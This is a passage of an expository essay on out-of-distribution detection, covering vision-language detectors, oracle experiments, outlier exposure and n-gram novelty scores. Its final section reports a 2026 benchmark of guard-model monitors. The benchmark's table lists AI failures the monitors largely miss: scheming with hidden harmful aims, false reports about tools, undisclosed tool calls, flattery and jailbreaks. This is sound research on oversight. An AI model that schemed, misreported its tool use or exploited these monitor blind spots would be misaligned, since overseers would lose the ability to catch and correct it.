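Information about the out-distribution helps much more than a better network. Vision-language models can measure how well an image matches any phrase, so a detector can compare how well an image matches ImageNet's 1,000 class names with how well it matches a list of other names. With SigLIP2-g, one of the best such models in the tests, 5,000 names from a general dictionary gave a false-positive rate of 68.9%. A language model's list of near relatives of each class lowered the rate to 51.3%, and the 522 correct names lowered it to 6.0%. The last result uses the answers, so it isn't a fair test of detection, but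 it shows that the model's representation already distinguishes most of these images from ImageNet's classes and that the detector lacks a description of Q.

### One trained network in place of a function class

Most of these detectors use only what a single trained network computes. Li and colleagues tested how much this limits them. They trained a linear classifier on features from four ImageNet-1k networks, using examples of both in-distribution and OOD images, and measured how well this "oracle" separated new images of the two kinds.

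The oracle applies the separation definition with G as the class of halfspaces in a network's feature space. Unlike ordinary detectors, it has the advantage of learning from Q. Even so, it could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes that its makers had checked for contamination. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the same features. That seems too strong, because a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one cannot, but the oracle is a reasonable guide to what simple detectors could achieve.

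Real detectors fell well short of the oracle, and much of the shortfall came from features irrelevant to the task. When Li and colleagues used OOD images to choose the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one out-distribution worked poorly for others. In one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at recognising textures and iNaturalist images.

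A smaller experiment shows most clearly that a trained network can fail to learn features that distinguish a new class from the training classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, and it correctly classified 95% of new images from these classes. The training task had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and when it was shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

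The same dogs are clearly OOD relative to the whole function class. A ResNet-18 also trained on dogs can distinguish most of them from cats, so the function class contains a good detector. The disagreement definition should flag the dogs too, because such flexible networks can fit the three training classes and still label dogs differently. Replacing the function class with one of its trained networks therefore changes whether the dogs count as OOD. A trained network can fail to distinguish an input that is OOD for the function class from its training data, depending on which features it learned. The plain black images that ConvNeXt accepted and the transformer rejected are another example.

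Training several models, or estimating a distribution over a model's parameters, should in principle recover some of the missing disagreement. Li and colleagues tried this for the last layer of a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the estimated uncertainty shrank and OOD detection got worse. They conclude that measuring uncertainty about parameters is different from determining whether an input is OOD.

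That conclusion is right for their experiment, but it depends on the function class. With the features fixed, only the last layer can vary, so functions that fit enough data can differ little on any input. The thresholds on the line that fit the data still label 0.5 differently, however large the sample.

### Larger models, outlier exposure and the case for detectors

Larger networks may keep more of the features that detectors need, but increasing model size did not eliminate detection errors in Li and colleagues' comparison of twelve models. Even with the largest, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error (one minus its AUROC) was more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best ordinary detector did worse than the oracle at every size.

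In a wider comparison of 54 models, better classifiers were generally better detectors. On ImageNet-OOD, models performed much better if they had first trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that supplied the ImageNet-OOD images. This pretraining had already exposed the network to the test classes, although they were new to the final classifier, so it is unclear whether they were still outside the training distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether such pretraining especially helped on NINCO classes that overlapped with ImageNet-21k, and found no substantial difference between those classes and the rest.

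Another remedy, outlier exposure, adds a second set of images during training and penalises the network unless it assigns equal probability to every class on them. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this improved detection on most of the unseen-class benchmarks, though not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under covariate shift, such as noisy or blurred versions of CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary training may therefore be better for users who want the classifier to recognise such images.

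Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans in "other", but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

Detectors still do well on many benchmarks. EVA02-L accepted only 1.2% of the iNaturalist plants and 5.8% of the OpenImage-O images. Bitterwolf and colleagues sampled the existing test sets and cleaned the samples, and EVA02-L accepted 12.2% of the 2,715 images that remained. Li and colleagues acknowledge that detectors sometimes achieve reasonable results and that extensive pre-training usually helps. Their network was also trained to tell apart airplanes, cats and trucks, which required it to learn unusually little about animals, whereas a network with 1,000 classes has to distinguish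 more than a hundred breeds of dog.

The successes seem real, but they are evidence about particular out-distributions. A user who expects unfamiliar plants has good grounds for trusting a detector that rejects nearly all of them, but that result is little evidence that the detector will reject fur seals. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Estimating that probability again requires an assumption about Q, and they call the meaning of OOD "user-defined".

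### When the training data are vast or undisclosed

The unseen-class definition needs a list of classes, and a model that answers in free text has none. Lin and colleagues argue that the definition breaks down for vision-language models because their vocabulary is open-ended and most developers do not disclose the training data. Without that data, outsiders cannot check whether a category is new to the model.

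Their substitute definition counts an object as OOD if it has little to do with the main subject of the picture or appears in an unusual form. To find examples, they use several models that score how well an image matches the name of an object in it. Objects that all the models classify as OOD form the hard part of the benchmark, and objects that only some classify as OOD form the easier part. People then check the selection. This definition can be applied without the training data, but it measures how weakly models connect an image with a word. An image could qualify even if it had been in the training set, and models score lower on such images partly because of how the researchers chose them.

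Researchers can avoid uncertainty about the training data by training a small model themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with TinyStories, a collection of children's stories generated by GPT-4. The stories should contain almost no spelling mistakes, so misspelt words should be new to a model trained only on these stories. The model processes text one character at a time, so a typo doesn't also change how the text divides into tokens. The share of misspelt words then controls the size of the shift.

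When a larger model's training corpus is public, one can count how often parts of a test sentence occur in it. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) counts how often each run of six consecutive tokens in a test sentence occurs in the training corpus of the open model OLMo 2, and scores the sentence by the logarithm of the average count. This score tracks perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, which supports using perplexity when the corpus is not public.

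The score still depends on choices that the corpus doesn't determine. If nine of a sentence's ten such runs never occur in the corpus and the tenth occurs a million times, the sentence gets the same score as one whose ten runs each occur 100,000 times. A paraphrase of a famous passage can also score as new even though its content is familiar.

The problem matters in practice for guard models, classifiers that flag unsafe conversations between people and AI systems, because developers want to know whether they catch kinds of failure that nobody anticipated. Commercial guard models are trained on safety datasets so large that it is hard to find a failure they don't include. A 2026 benchmark therefore uses its own monitors, trained on a restricted set of conversations that excludes seven kinds of failure. As a check, a language model searched the training and test data for conversations that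 matched a description of each kind. For extreme flattery, it found matches in 0.3% of the guard models' training conversations and in all the test conversations.

They then combined the guard model with two OOD detectors, one based on perplexity and the other on Mahalanobis distance. The combined score is the guard's score plus a multiple of the OOD score. They chose the largest multiple that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, which required no OOD data. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations that each monitor caught when its cut-off was set to flag 1% of ordinary safe ones. The monitors here use Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google.

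| Unsafe conversations | Guard model alone | With both OOD detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds, as in training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks, such as harmful requests in code | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| False reports about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Undisclosed tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure program code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming, with a hidden harmful aim in the written reasoning | 37.1% | 51.4% |
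| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Advice that subtly harms the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |

The published averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, include the familiar kinds in the first row. For the seven new kinds alone, the averages are 31.3% and 39.2%. The gain is useful. In another family of models, it let a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor match a plain guard model about twenty times its size. But both monitors caught less than 3% of the insecure code and less than 3% of the two kinds of deceptive tool use.

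An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single model, with an average of 37.1%. Their outputs were highly correlated, so they tended to make the same mistakes on new inputs. A few networks that share a starting point and training data are a poor sample of all the functions that fit those data.

Detecting novelty also caused a new kind of false alarm. The researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili, a language absent from the monitors' training set. The guard model alone flagged none of them, while the guard combined with both OOD detectors flagged 97.8%. The detectors were right that these inputs were outside the training set, but a user who wants warnings about unsafe behaviour would consider every flag a mistake. The guard combined with Mahalanobis distance alone flagged 98.4%, and adding 20 Swahili conversations to that detector's training data cut the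 rate to 7.6%.

Restricting the training set lets us identify inputs outside the data for these monitors' final stage of training, but not inputs outside all their training data. They all started from language models that had already been trained on an enormous and largely undisclosed body of text, which almost certainly included Swahili, flattery and insecure code. P could be the distribution of the restricted conversations, of the earlier text, or of some mixture of the two. A Swahili greeting is OOD under the first choice but probably not under the second. If the earlier text were published, people could search it for the greeting, but they would still have to decide which stages of training count and whether a translation or paraphrase of a training text is a new input.
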